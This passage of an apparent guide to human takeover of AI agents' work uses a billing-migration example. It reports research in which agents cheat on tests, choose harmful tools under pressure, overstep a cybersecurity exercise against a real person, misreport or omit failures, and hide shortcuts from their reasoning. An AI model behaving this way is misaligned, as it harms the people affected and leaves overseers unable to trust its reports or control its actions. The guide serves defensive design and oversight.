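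A stationary car with its hazard lights on is usually safer than one that nobody is driving, but pausing the migration agent at 18:50 would not help the 40 customers, because the billing system runs on its own schedule and would still send their invoices.

In other ways software is more forgiving. A team can hold invoices, restore a backup or call in a second engineer, while a driver at 130 km/h has no equivalent options. The general findings of the driving studies probably carry over, such as the value of practice and of audible alerts. But we can't infer from them how long an engineer needs to take over, because that depends largely on how well she understands what the agent has done. Researchers have begun to measure this understanding among programmers.

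### What people understand of an agent's work

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. They randomly assigned each student either an AI agent that edited the student's code directly or an AI chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so students using the chatbot had to write or adapt the code themselves. Students had up to 50 minutes and didn't know a test would follow.

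Each student then answered up to 12 questions about their own website's code, without being able to look at it apart from the extracts in the questions. Agent users finished the website faster and more accurately but understood it less well:

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent extracts is yours? | 59% | 96% |
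| What is this extract for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this extract changed? | 74% | 75% |

Agent users scored little better than the 50% expected from guessing when they had to recognise their own code. The last two questions matter more for a takeover, because an engineer doesn't need to recognise every line but does need to know what a part does and what will happen if she changes it. Agent users were much worse at explaining what an extract was for and about as good at predicting the effect of a change. The researchers suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy.

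Next, the students had 20 minutes to add three features, including a reset button. Everyone used the chatbot for this, so the agent users no longer had their agent, much like a person taking over from one. They scored 3.8 percentage points higher than the students who had used the chatbot before, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.71).

Two opposing effects produced that near-tie. In the researchers' statistical model, agent users gained 17.7 points from starting with better websites and lost 20.4 points from their weaker understanding. Once the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the first website, the result reversed, and agent users did worse than chatbot users at extending their code.

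The reversal is weaker evidence than the gap in understanding because students were randomly assigned a tool, but not a level of accuracy on their first website. Controlling for that accuracy means comparing ordinary agent users with chatbot users who built an equally good website largely by themselves, and who may have been stronger programmers in ways the background quiz didn't measure. The near-tie also matters for teams, because it suggests that a person who takes over good work she barely understands may do about as well as one who takes over worse work she understands thoroughly.

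How the students reviewed the agent's edits may also have mattered. The seven who accepted edits file by file scored 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for the six who let edits through by sending the next prompt. The file-by-file group also knew more about web programming beforehand, and still scored below the average chatbot user. Students' ratings of their own understanding roughly matched their scores, so asking "Could you take this over now?" may be a quick and fairly informative check.

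The participants were students working on one small task with GPT-4.1, which newer models have long since surpassed. They answered the questions straight after finishing, so an engineer who last looked at a batch three hours ago may remember less than they did.

A smaller study suggests that experienced programmers can have the same problem. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, observed ten professional developers using GitHub Copilot to add features to an unfamiliar application of about 67,000 lines. Automated tests measured how much of the work succeeded, and interviews measured how well the developers could explain it. Success and understanding mostly went together, with eight of the ten above the median on both or on neither. But one developer, whose code passed 112 of the 136 tests, scored 0 out of 14 for understanding and said, "No understanding; I didn't really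 look at any files". Another developer's code passed only 31 tests, but that developer explained the work well.

In a study of ten developers, the five who understood their work best spent 16 percentage points more of the session watching the agent than the others did, and asked it to check its own work less often. They hardly read any code. With so few people and no comparison group, the study can't show that watching produced the understanding. It does show that passed tests are weak evidence that the person responsible could take over.

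### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the broader claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for the rare case the machine can't handle.

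A person overseeing AI agents may have to follow plans, tool calls and results that arrive faster than anyone can read them. She may then fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan. As she approves more and does less, she can lose track of the current work. Over time, she can also lose the expertise and the habit of doubt that she needs to judge it. Developers may make this worse if they train agents on users' approvals, because tired users may approve whatever is easy to skim, and training will then favour agents that produce such work.

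The studies of programmers support the claim that people lose track of the current work. They don't show whether people lose expertise, because each study followed its participants for only one session. Testing that would require measuring the same people repeatedly over months and comparing them with similar people who didn't use agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on other uses of AI that reports fading skills, and an essay-writing study that found weaker brain connectivity, which they describe as initial evidence. They present the training loop as a possibility that no one has yet observed.

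The student experiment also can't separate two parts of "oversight", writing less code and reviewing more of it, because agent users did both. Their poorer understanding may come entirely from writing less, in which case reviewing did no harm but was a weak substitute for writing.

Some evidence suggests that people may learn to supervise agents better, as critics of the argument expect. Drivers were one second faster at their second takeover, and Anthropic's experienced Claude Code users interrupted the agent more often than new ones. Mitchell and colleagues reply that adapting to agents is harder than adapting to search engines was, because people only had to judge a search engine's results, whereas an agent takes actions and a person has to authorise each step of its plan as it unfolds. Both sides could be right, since someone can get quicker at stepping in while forgetting how to do the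 work.

The migration team doesn't need to settle this, because even the well-supported part of the argument means that being responsible for a batch won't by itself make the evening engineer understand it.

### Four ways to close the gap

The engineer needs 19 minutes and has 10. The team can give her more time, reduce the time she needs, or arrange for the deadline to do no harm. The times below are in minutes:

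| Remedy | Notice | Understand | Act | Total | Available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 12 | 5 | 19 | 10 | 9 late |
| Alert at 18:30 | 2 | 12 | 5 | 19 | 30 | 11 to spare |
| Shorter briefing | 2 | 4 | 5 | 11 | 10 | 1 late |
| Engineer already involved | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 1 to spare |
| Hold the billing run first | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 6 to spare |

**An earlier alert** is the simplest remedy when the team knows the deadline, because they can set its time by counting back from the event. An alert at 18:41 would leave exactly 19 minutes, with no spare time if the engineer is slower than usual. If the engineer's slowest practice run took 28 minutes, the alert has to come by 18:32. The agent would then have to look for problems earlier, for instance by comparing every discount at 18:00. Earlier checks may raise more false alarms, such as discounts that a colleague was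 about to correct.

**A shorter briefing** reduces the time she spends understanding the problem. A full handoff note is too long. She needs to know what will happen, when, and what she can do about it: "At 19:00 the system will bill 40 customers without their discounts. No invoices have gone out. You can hold the run or restore the discounts." Even if this cuts the 12 minutes to 4, she finishes a minute late, because she needs 2 minutes to notice and 5 to act, which leaves only 3 to understand the problem.

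**Keeping a person involved** means giving her some of the work, since reviewing seems a poor substitute for doing it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI and record their own judgement before seeing the agent's. The engineer could migrate one account in every batch herself. At six minutes each, 20 accounts would take two hours. Whoever is on call has to do this, because the day engineer's familiarity won't help at 18:50. No study here tests whether such a small share of the work is enough.

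**A safe state** is a condition in which work can wait for someone to take it over without getting worse. Here, that means holding the billing run. The engineer needs only 4 minutes to do this because she doesn't have to understand what happened to the discounts first. She can then spend the other 15 minutes or more on the repair, without having to finish by 19:00. She also avoids choosing a repair in a hurry, when people may judge less well.

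### Designing the safe state

A safe state that depends on the engineer still fails if she is away from her desk. The team can borrow the sequence from the UN regulation, with times that suit billing:

| Time | If nobody has accepted the takeover |
|---|---|
| 18:50 | The agent sounds an alert and starts no new accounts |
| 18:53 | The system alerts the other person on the evening shift |
| 18:56 | The billing system holds the run |
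| 19:00 | No invoices go out |

Holding the run at 18:56 leaves four minutes to confirm that the hold has worked. The team should set up the hold in the billing system, because a crashed agent can't place one. Reversing the default is safer still, so that the run starts only if an engineer has approved it that evening. Then a missed alert delays the invoices instead of letting wrong ones go out.

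The team also has to decide what "stopped" means for each account. If the agent halts halfway through a switch, a customer may be active in both systems and get two bills, or in neither and get none. The agent should therefore finish or reverse the switch before it stops. In the safe state, every customer is active in exactly one system and no invoice can go out.

Most safe states are temporary. If the company collects payments at six the next morning, a hold placed this evening gives the team about 11 hours to fix the problem. The alert should state that limit, because an engineer who reads only "billing on hold" might reasonably leave it until nine in the morning.

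Leaving the safe state should require a deliberate decision. Just as the car stays put until a person moves it, the billing run should stay on hold until the engineer on shift releases it. Before releasing it, she should confirm which accounts she has repaired and which ones the run will bill. Clicking "acknowledge" shows only that someone has seen the alert, so it shouldn't cancel the hold.

The team can rehearse this on the copied billing systems. Someone triggers an alert without warning while the engineer is doing other work and times how long she takes to notice, understand and act. The first attempt is probably the most realistic, because people get faster once they expect the test. In another rehearsal, nobody answers the alert, and the team checks at 19:00 that the copied system has produced no invoices.

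## How time pressure changes people's judgement and agents' conduct

The automatic hold at 18:56 protects customers if nobody answers the alert. If the evening engineer does answer, she has to judge the agent's proposed repair in a hurry, and the agent may be working to the same deadline. Time pressure affects people and agents differently, and researchers have studied the two separately.

### Accepting wrong advice in a hurry

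In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) had people prescribe medicine to sick aliens. Each puzzle gave an alien's symptoms and a set of rules, and the best medicine was the one that used the most symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the larger of two experiments, 316 people solved puzzles for 20 minutes, some with a 60-second countdown on each puzzle. When the countdown ended, its numbers turned red, but people could still answer.

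| When the AI's advice appeared | Score without timer → with timer | Seconds per puzzle | Flawed advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | Does not apply |
| With the puzzle | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| After the person's own first answer | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

People in a hurry benefited most from advice, because they scored far worse without it, but they also checked it less. About 40 in every 100 recommendations were wrong or second-best. People who saw the advice with the puzzle accepted roughly 24 of those 40 when timed and 16 when untimed. Answering before seeing the advice kept the number down to about 18 but added 14 seconds per puzzle.

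In the smaller experiment, the 159 participants did not accept significantly more flawed advice when working against a timer. They alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the timer. Those who had worked against the timer kept up the pace after it disappeared, so the blocks without it were a poor comparison.

Other experiments also found that people rely on AI more when they are short of time, but did not consistently find that they accept more of its mistakes. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people saw pairs of photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and judged whether each pair showed the same person. They then saw the answer from a simulated face recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and answered again. They changed their answers in 17.7% of cases after a 2-second view and 14.8% after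 a 10-second view, partly because their hurried first answers were wrong more often.

When the system was wrong, its advice reduced people's accuracy by 44% after the shortest view and 31% after the longest. That difference could be due to chance, since the system made only two mistakes at each time limit. Even with 10 seconds, people with the system's help were right 79.8% of the time, well below the system's accuracy on its own.

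The effect of time pressure also depends on which part of the decision people have to rush. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) gave people spatial reasoning and counting tasks, and limited either the time for a first answer or the time to weigh the AI's suggestion afterwards. The effect of shortening the first period depended on the task. People with more time in the second period were more likely to follow the AI. So an engineer who sees an agent's better proposal with one minute left may stick with her own.

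Time pressure also has mixed effects on experts. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, half of them against a 10-second countdown. With the countdown, the specialists relied more on an AI's estimates but showed less confirmation bias, here the tendency to follow a wrong AI estimate more readily because it resembles one's own wrong estimate. The researchers had expected the opposite.

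### Whether help should come early or late

An experiment with a longer task suggests that it isn't best to keep the agent quiet until the engineer has made up her mind, even if answering first protects people from bad advice. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people seven documents about a polluted water supply and had them write an essay on whether a town should accept the polluter's offer. They had either 10 or 30 minutes. The table shows their average scores, with points added for valid arguments and good use of sources and subtracted for errors.

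| When a chatbot was available | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People given 10 minutes did better if they had the chatbot from the start than if they got it near the end. When people had 30 minutes, those who started without it did better on average. This reversal is clear in the data as a whole, but no difference between individual groups at 30 minutes was significant, nor was the advantage of early help over no help at 10 minutes. The chatbot rarely if ever misreported the documents, so the experiment can't show whether hurried people would have caught its mistakes.

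These results seem to conflict with those of Swaroop and colleagues, but the tasks differed. The alien puzzles fitted on one screen, whereas the essay required people to gather facts from several documents, as the engineer must do with two billing systems and a log. It may therefore help to give people the facts immediately but delay recommendations, though no experiment here tests that combination. For example, the agent can show the engineer which 40 accounts have lost their discounts and what each discount was, but hide its proposed repair until she has written down her own.

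Withholding the recommendation altogether would probably go too far. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* describes an experiment in which 35 medical providers decided how to treat injured patients. They were more likely to decide correctly with an AI's summary and recommendations than with no AI, though there was also a trade-off between accuracy and time.

### From advice to action

In all these experiments the AI only gave advice, and nothing happened until a person answered. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) summarises a closer parallel to working with agents, a study by Tatasciore and Loft (2024) in which people supervised unmanned vehicles and accepted or rejected an automated plan for each mission. They caught fewer of the automation's mistakes with 12 seconds to decide than with 25.

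An agent may also act before anyone checks its work. If the migration agent has already changed ten records, the engineer has to judge those changes as well as the next one, and rejecting the next one doesn't restore the records. The experiments didn't measure that extra difficulty. Participants mostly had seconds to decide, and their mistakes had little consequence for them.

Time pressure may also make people feel less responsible for their decisions. Salatino and colleagues had 36 military cadets and officers decide whether to launch simulated drone attacks. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants rated their responsibility at 70.8 when they had 4 seconds to decide and 73.3 when they had 15. AI advice lowered the rating more, from 75.2 to 69.1. Both effects are small, and the researchers report no effect of time pressure on how often participants attacked.

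### Agents facing deadlines and impossible tasks

Two benchmarks from 2025 tested whether agents break rules that make a task harder to finish. In *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), an agent could complete each task with a safe tool or a harmful one. Its instructions warned against the harmful tool and explained the consequences of using it. But the safe tool kept returning errors, and messages then added six kinds of pressure, including deadlines, shortages of money or resources, and threats to the agent's survival.

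The four models that the researchers examined most closely all chose the harmful tool considerably more often under pressure. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, scoring 79.0% on the researchers' measure of this tendency. Tool names also mattered. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% when the harmful tools had alarming names and 59.3% when they had harmless-sounding ones, although the warnings were the same. For a billing team, this suggests that a command called "fast release" could be more dangerous than one called "skip all checks".

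*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered programming tasks so that the software tests contradicted the written specification, and told agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. An agent could then pass only by cheating. On one set of realistic software problems, GPT-5 passed 54% of the time. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

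Letting agents stop and flag the task for a person cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%, but changed Claude Opus 4.1's much less. Clearer instructions also reduced cheating. On simpler programming problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time when told to pass all the tests, and 1% when told to stop and explain any test that contradicted the specification. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but made agents worse at ordinary tasks.

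All of the models tested have since been replaced by newer ones, and the best of the tested models rarely took dangerous shortcuts in the Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark or cheated in Gray Swan's scenarios. Neither test isolates the effect of a deadline, so a team that cares about deadlines has to test its own agent with one.

### A deadline in the prompt and a real limit

A language model has no clock of its own, so unless the software supplies the time, its only information about a deadline is what somebody has told it. A stated deadline can change which actions an agent will take even when it has plenty of time. A real limit, such as a session that ends at 18:56, can leave a repair half finished even if the agent never considers a shortcut.

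PropensityBench mainly tested pressure stated in messages. ImpossibleBench tested a real obstacle, but one that more time would not have removed. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark for agents that keep live software running, comes closer to a real shortage of time. New faults arrive more and more often while the agent is still repairing earlier ones, and each repair uses up time and resources. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. On an older benchmark that presents one incident at a time, agents resolved up to 78.5% of incidents. The two scores measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of pressure, but success on single incidents is clearly weak evidence that an agent can handle several at once.

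The migration team can separate the two kinds of pressure by running the same practice repair under four conditions:

| | The session has no time limit | The session ends after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent hears of no deadline** | Normal performance | Does it leave accounts half changed? |
| **The agent hears "invoices go out in 10 minutes"** | Does it skip checks it has time for? | Does it choose what to finish, and report the rest? |

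If the agent skips checks only when someone mentions the deadline, the team can change what it says to the agent. If the agent leaves work half finished when the session ends, the team needs smaller steps or an earlier cut-off.

### Whether models recognise a test

Critics of such tests often object that a model may realise the situation is artificial. It might then behave better than usual because it expects someone to be watching, or worse because it treats the scenario as a game in which nobody can be hurt. The measured rate could therefore be a poor guide to its conduct at work. Sehwag and colleagues conclude from the effect of innocent tool names in PropensityBench that models react to obvious danger words without thinking about consequences, but absurdly alarming names may also have shown models that they were being tested.

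One reply is to compare conditions and give less weight to the absolute rates. If a model is equally suspicious of a scenario with and without a deadline, the difference in rates between the two versions still reflects the deadline. This works less well if the pressure messages themselves make the scenario look contrived.

The behaviour also occurs outside tests. Zhong and colleagues cite a developer whose assistant, faced with failing tests, "just casually deleted my test file". The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was also doing routine work. These cases don't show how often the behaviour occurs. A trial on copies of the team's own billing systems, with an ordinary request and no dramatic threats, should be harder for an agent to recognise as a test than a published scenario, and its results would be more relevant to the team.

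### Agents in live incident response

Software operations teams already use agents under time pressure, when a service fails and customers are waiting. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on large online systems, reports results for two of these agents. XiHe assisted with more than 3,000 incidents in 12 months. It identified causes with 94.6% accuracy and cut the time to find them by 25.8%. KRCA cut diagnosis time by 77.3% over six months. It identified the faulty service with 88% accuracy and the type of failure with 79%.

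According to the review, every such report comes from the company that built the agent, and nobody has independently replicated the results. The reductions also apply only to diagnosis, which is one part of handling an emergency. In the takeover at 18:50, the evening engineer needed 19 minutes but had only 10, and 12 of the 19 went on understanding the discount problem. If an agent shortened those 12 minutes by 25.8%, she would still need about 16 minutes in all. A 77.3% reduction would bring the total to 9.7 minutes, leaving her about 17 seconds, which is too little time to question the diagnosis. At KRCA's accuracy, roughly one diagnosis in five would name the wrong type of failure.

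Teams often deal with this by limiting what the agent can do. One organisation interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) allowed its incident agents only to read the live systems and write reports for engineers. Others let agents change a separate copy of the live system, where fixed rules checked the result before it reached the original. The interviews didn't measure how many failures these limits prevented.

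A repair can also silence the alarm but damage something else. Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, criticise earlier benchmarks for using toy systems and simple checks of the final state. They use real open-source applications under continuous load for their 20 tasks, and check that the rest of the system stays healthy during the repair. The equivalent check for the migration is that restoring 40 discounts has not altered any balance or billing period.

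### Rules for the last half hour

The billing team can make most of the hard choices before anyone is in a hurry. Suppose its script now compares discounts too, and the billing system holds the 19:00 run at 18:56 unless the engineer has released it. For the half hour before the run, the team might agree on these rules:

| Decision | Rule from 18:30 to 19:00 |
|---|---|
| Who leads | The evening engineer. If she doesn't respond within three minutes of an alert, the other person on the shift takes over but may only hold the run. |
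| What the agent may do | Read both systems, list the affected accounts and propose a repair |
| What stays forbidden to the agent | Changing discounts, releasing invoices, turning off a check, or using any login except its own |
| What can wait | New account switches, the full handoff note, routine progress messages |
| What nobody may skip | The log, the version check on every change, and the script's comparison of every repaired account |
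| When to give up on a repair | If the repair hasn't started by 18:47, the leader holds the run. |

A check can wait if someone can still do it before a customer is harmed. The handoff note can arrive at 19:30 without harming anyone, but the script's comparison can't wait that long, because any wrong discount would already be on an invoice.

The billing system would hold the run at 18:56. The repair takes 5 minutes and the script takes another 4, so the limit for starting work is 18:47. Suppose the script finds the missing discounts at 18:34, and the engineer notices the alert at 18:36 but doesn't understand the problem until 18:48. She could still repair the discounts by 18:53 and release the run without checking them, and that shortcut may look sensible at the time. Under the rule, she holds the run and doesn't have to weigh the risk with eight minutes left.

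The agent needs an exit like the one in ImpossibleBench. Its instructions could read: "If you cannot prepare a repair without breaking a rule, stop, list the accounts and tell the engineer. This counts as completing the task." Access controls should also enforce the prohibitions, because some models in the Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark became more willing to drop a check when several colleagues asked.

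The emergency rules should end as soon as the hold is in place. In the smaller experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people kept hurrying after the timer was gone, and the engineer might do the same even though she has the whole evening for the repair. A message such as "Billing is on hold until I release it. Normal checks apply from 18:50" lets the rest of the team know, and reminds her, that the repair no longer has to be fast.

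## Establishing what an agent did and why

Once billing is on hold, the team has time to find out how 40 customers lost their discounts. The agent may have ignored the discount field, the old system may have returned it empty, or an engineer may have changed a setting that afternoon. Each cause needs a different fix, but the accounts look the same in all three cases.

### Four kinds of evidence

The engineer can start with the current state of whatever changed, in this case the accounts in both billing systems. She can also read the action log, where the surrounding system records what the agent did, and the self-report, where the agent explains what it did and why. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and the software can save that text.

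| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| State of the world | What is true now, such as 40 accounts without discounts | Who caused it, and any change that someone has since reversed |
| Action log | Which login did what, when, and with what result | Actions in systems that keep no log, and the reason for any action |
| Self-report | What the agent claims, which suggests where to look | Anything the agent lost track of, got wrong or left out |
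| Written reasoning | What the model wrote before it acted | Anything that influenced the model but that it didn't write down |

The contents of the billing system are the strongest evidence of what happened, because a false report can't change them. The log is nearly as reliable, provided the agent's login can't edit it. The agent's written reasoning is the weakest evidence because it mostly describes plans, and an agent that writes "I will check the discounts next" may never check them.

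The order is different when the question is why the agent acted. The state and the log can rule out explanations, but they don't contain the agent's reasons. Written reasoning is usually better evidence than a self-report because the model produced it before acting. An explanation the agent gives afterwards, like the one Crane got after the PocketOS deletion, may only be a plausible story that fits the damage.

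The first sign of a problem may come from something other than the agent's own account. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI learned of an incident in its own testing on 28 July 2026 because its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. It found only after that that some of the agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations.

### What a log entry should contain

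An entry such as "Account 283 switched" is enough for counting accounts, but it doesn't help to explain a missing discount. A more useful entry has six fields:

| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised by | Permission to switch monthly accounts, granted by the day engineer on 1 June | Was the agent allowed to do this? |
| Input seen | Account 283, version 9: £85, monthly, discount field empty | What information did the agent have? |
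| Action | Switch account 283, key "migrate-283" | What did it try to do? |
| Result | New system created the record | Did it work? |
| Time | 3 June, 16:31:07 | What else was happening? |
| Model version | Versions of the model, the scaffold and the standing instructions | Would the agent behave the same way today? |

The discount field was already empty when the agent read it, so the engineer should examine the old system or the agent's request to it. If the field had contained a 10% discount, she would look at what the agent did after reading it.

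The input an agent received also affects how to judge its conduct. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Someone who saw only the models' actions would not know that they had been given false instructions.

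The result should come from the system that carried out the action. Agent software often saves a tool's response and the agent's comment on it in the same transcript. "Record created" from the billing system is log evidence, while the agent's comment that "the account is now safely migrated" is a self-report.

The agent needs to be able to add to the log without being able to change existing entries. Numbering the entries in order also helps, because deleting one then leaves a gap.

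### Why self-reports need checking

In an early case, Replit's assistant deleted a live database in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the software investor who was using it, wrote on X that the assistant had said the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried anyway and restored it. Anyone who had accepted the assistant's report would have given up on recoverable data.

Newer models can mislead in subtler ways. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each of computing on specialised chips to invent a better way to train AI models. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that human researchers had published but neither model had seen.

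GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, and 15% after the researchers accounted for slower training and excluded improvements that didn't count. Fable 5's method achieved no real improvement, although it reported one in its write-up.

Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs. Picking the best of several runs makes a useless method look good because results vary by chance. If a method does nothing and its scores vary around the baseline with a standard deviation of one point, then on average a single run will match the baseline, the best of five will beat it by about 1.2 points, and the best of ten will beat it by about 1.5.

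Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeated runs briefly and only for some measures, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. The transcripts showed that both models had recognised that the repeats would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both write-ups also overstated how original the methods were.

Owen and Bye note that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" about the methods and misled mainly by omission, so checking such a report sentence by sentence would miss much of the problem. A reviewer does better to start from the log, list what the agent did, and see what the report leaves out. In the migration, the agent might compare the balances in one batch four times, get a match only on the fourth attempt, and report that "the balances match". That is true, but it omits three failures, which may mean that the old system is returning unreliable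 data.

The test showed that a detailed, well-written report can be misleading, so good writing is a poor reason to skip checking it. The test covered one research problem and doesn't show how often agents misreport routine work. Owen and Bye also could not tell how far the misleading claims reflected intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

As with handoff notes, a team can make reports easier to check by asking the agent to link each claim to a log entry.

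### What written reasoning can show

In Epoch AI's test, written reasoning showed the purpose of the repeated runs, which could not have been learned from the log alone. Such reasoning is most convincing when it reveals something that the final report hides. If a model writes that a step will inflate its score and then takes that step, it probably does so knowingly.

An agent's silence about a shortcut is much weaker evidence of what it did. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any model Google released, in which what the model wrote in its reasoning accidentally affected a penalty for taking shortcuts. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The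 share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, 100 shortcuts at the start of training would have become 126 by the end. The number mentioned in the model's reasoning would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number left out would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that shortcuts were becoming rarer.

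In a comparable run where the penalty could not depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, which supports Google's view that the penalty taught the model to write less about them. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the episode to illustrate why Google doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

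Avoiding that mistake may not be enough to keep reasoning honest. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments in which openly available models learned to cheat during training. Some were trained with a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model. These models learned to cheat while writing as if they were solving the problem properly, even though the penalty wasn't aimed at the content of their reasoning.

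Some reasoning may also never appear as text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that OpenAI's Astra uses a technique called "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning. If the reports are correct, Astra's written reasoning would be a less complete record than an older model's.

Investigators at Anthropic are cautious about written reasoning for these reasons. They also consider what alternatives the model had and whether it behaved differently in similar runs. The migration team can make the same comparison by running the agent again in similar conditions.

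### Replaying the situation with one thing changed

A replay runs the same situation again with one thing changed. If the agent's behaviour also changes consistently over many runs, that thing probably influenced it. UK AISI used this method to investigate its July incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 acted against a real, unrelated software project during a cybersecurity exercise and tried to deceive the project's maintainer. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

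During the incident, the model's reasoning described the maintainer as a simulated part of the exercise. One possible explanation was therefore an honest mistake, in which case better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this in four steps:

1. They compacted the agent's history up to the point just before a key action, using the same process as in the original exercise.
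2. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the resulting summary, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise or that the internet connection was real.
3. In some runs, they let the model continue the task for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access produced the responses to its actions, so it couldn't affect anyone.
4. In other runs, they asked the model from the same starting point whether the action was within the exercise and whether it would harm a real person.

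The model's separately stated judgement did not predict its conduct. After about four additions, it said more often than not that the action would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet even with all 16 additions, it took the action in every run in which it continued the task.

The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to go ahead, but it still went ahead in 3 of 25 runs. The instruction clearly had an effect, since the model had gone ahead every time without it, but with only 25 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. A real prohibition would normally be in the user's or developer's instructions, where it might work better than in a summary.

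Five other models also frequently went ahead after saying, when asked, that the action would cause harm. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception among the seven tested. The result depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

The written reasoning was an unreliable guide here too. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the runs in which it went ahead contained any reasoning about harm to real people or systems. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, models often gave reasons that didn't support their answers. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file.

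All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to continue. Mythos 5 gave such reasons more often than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them well. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive is completing the task, though they had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

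Replays can also show that two agents with clean records behaved well for different reasons. In another test, with 100 simulated scenarios, neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 completed the forbidden action. In their written reasoning, Opus 5.5 mostly gave the limits of the task or the potential harm as its reason for stopping, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 might therefore do worse when there are fewer obstacles. This inference has the same weaknesses as the written reasoning it relies on.

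The largest uncertainty is whether the models recognised the replay as artificial. The researchers excluded GPT-6 Astra from the replays because it suspected this so often. Newer Claude models behaved better but also suspected more often that someone was testing their conduct, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Mythos 5 mentioned being tested in only 2% of runs across the 100 scenarios. The experiments covered only cybersecurity exercises, so the results may not apply to office work.

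A single replay proves little, because an agent can behave differently each time. In the original testing, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). An investigator who replayed a run once and saw no problem might wrongly conclude that there had been none.

The migration team can replay an incident on its copied billing systems if it has the agent's inputs and instructions from the time and the same versions of the model and scaffold, which is another reason to log them. The AISI results also suggest that asking the agent "Would you switch an account without checking its discount?" is a poor substitute for watching what it does.

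### What EU law requires

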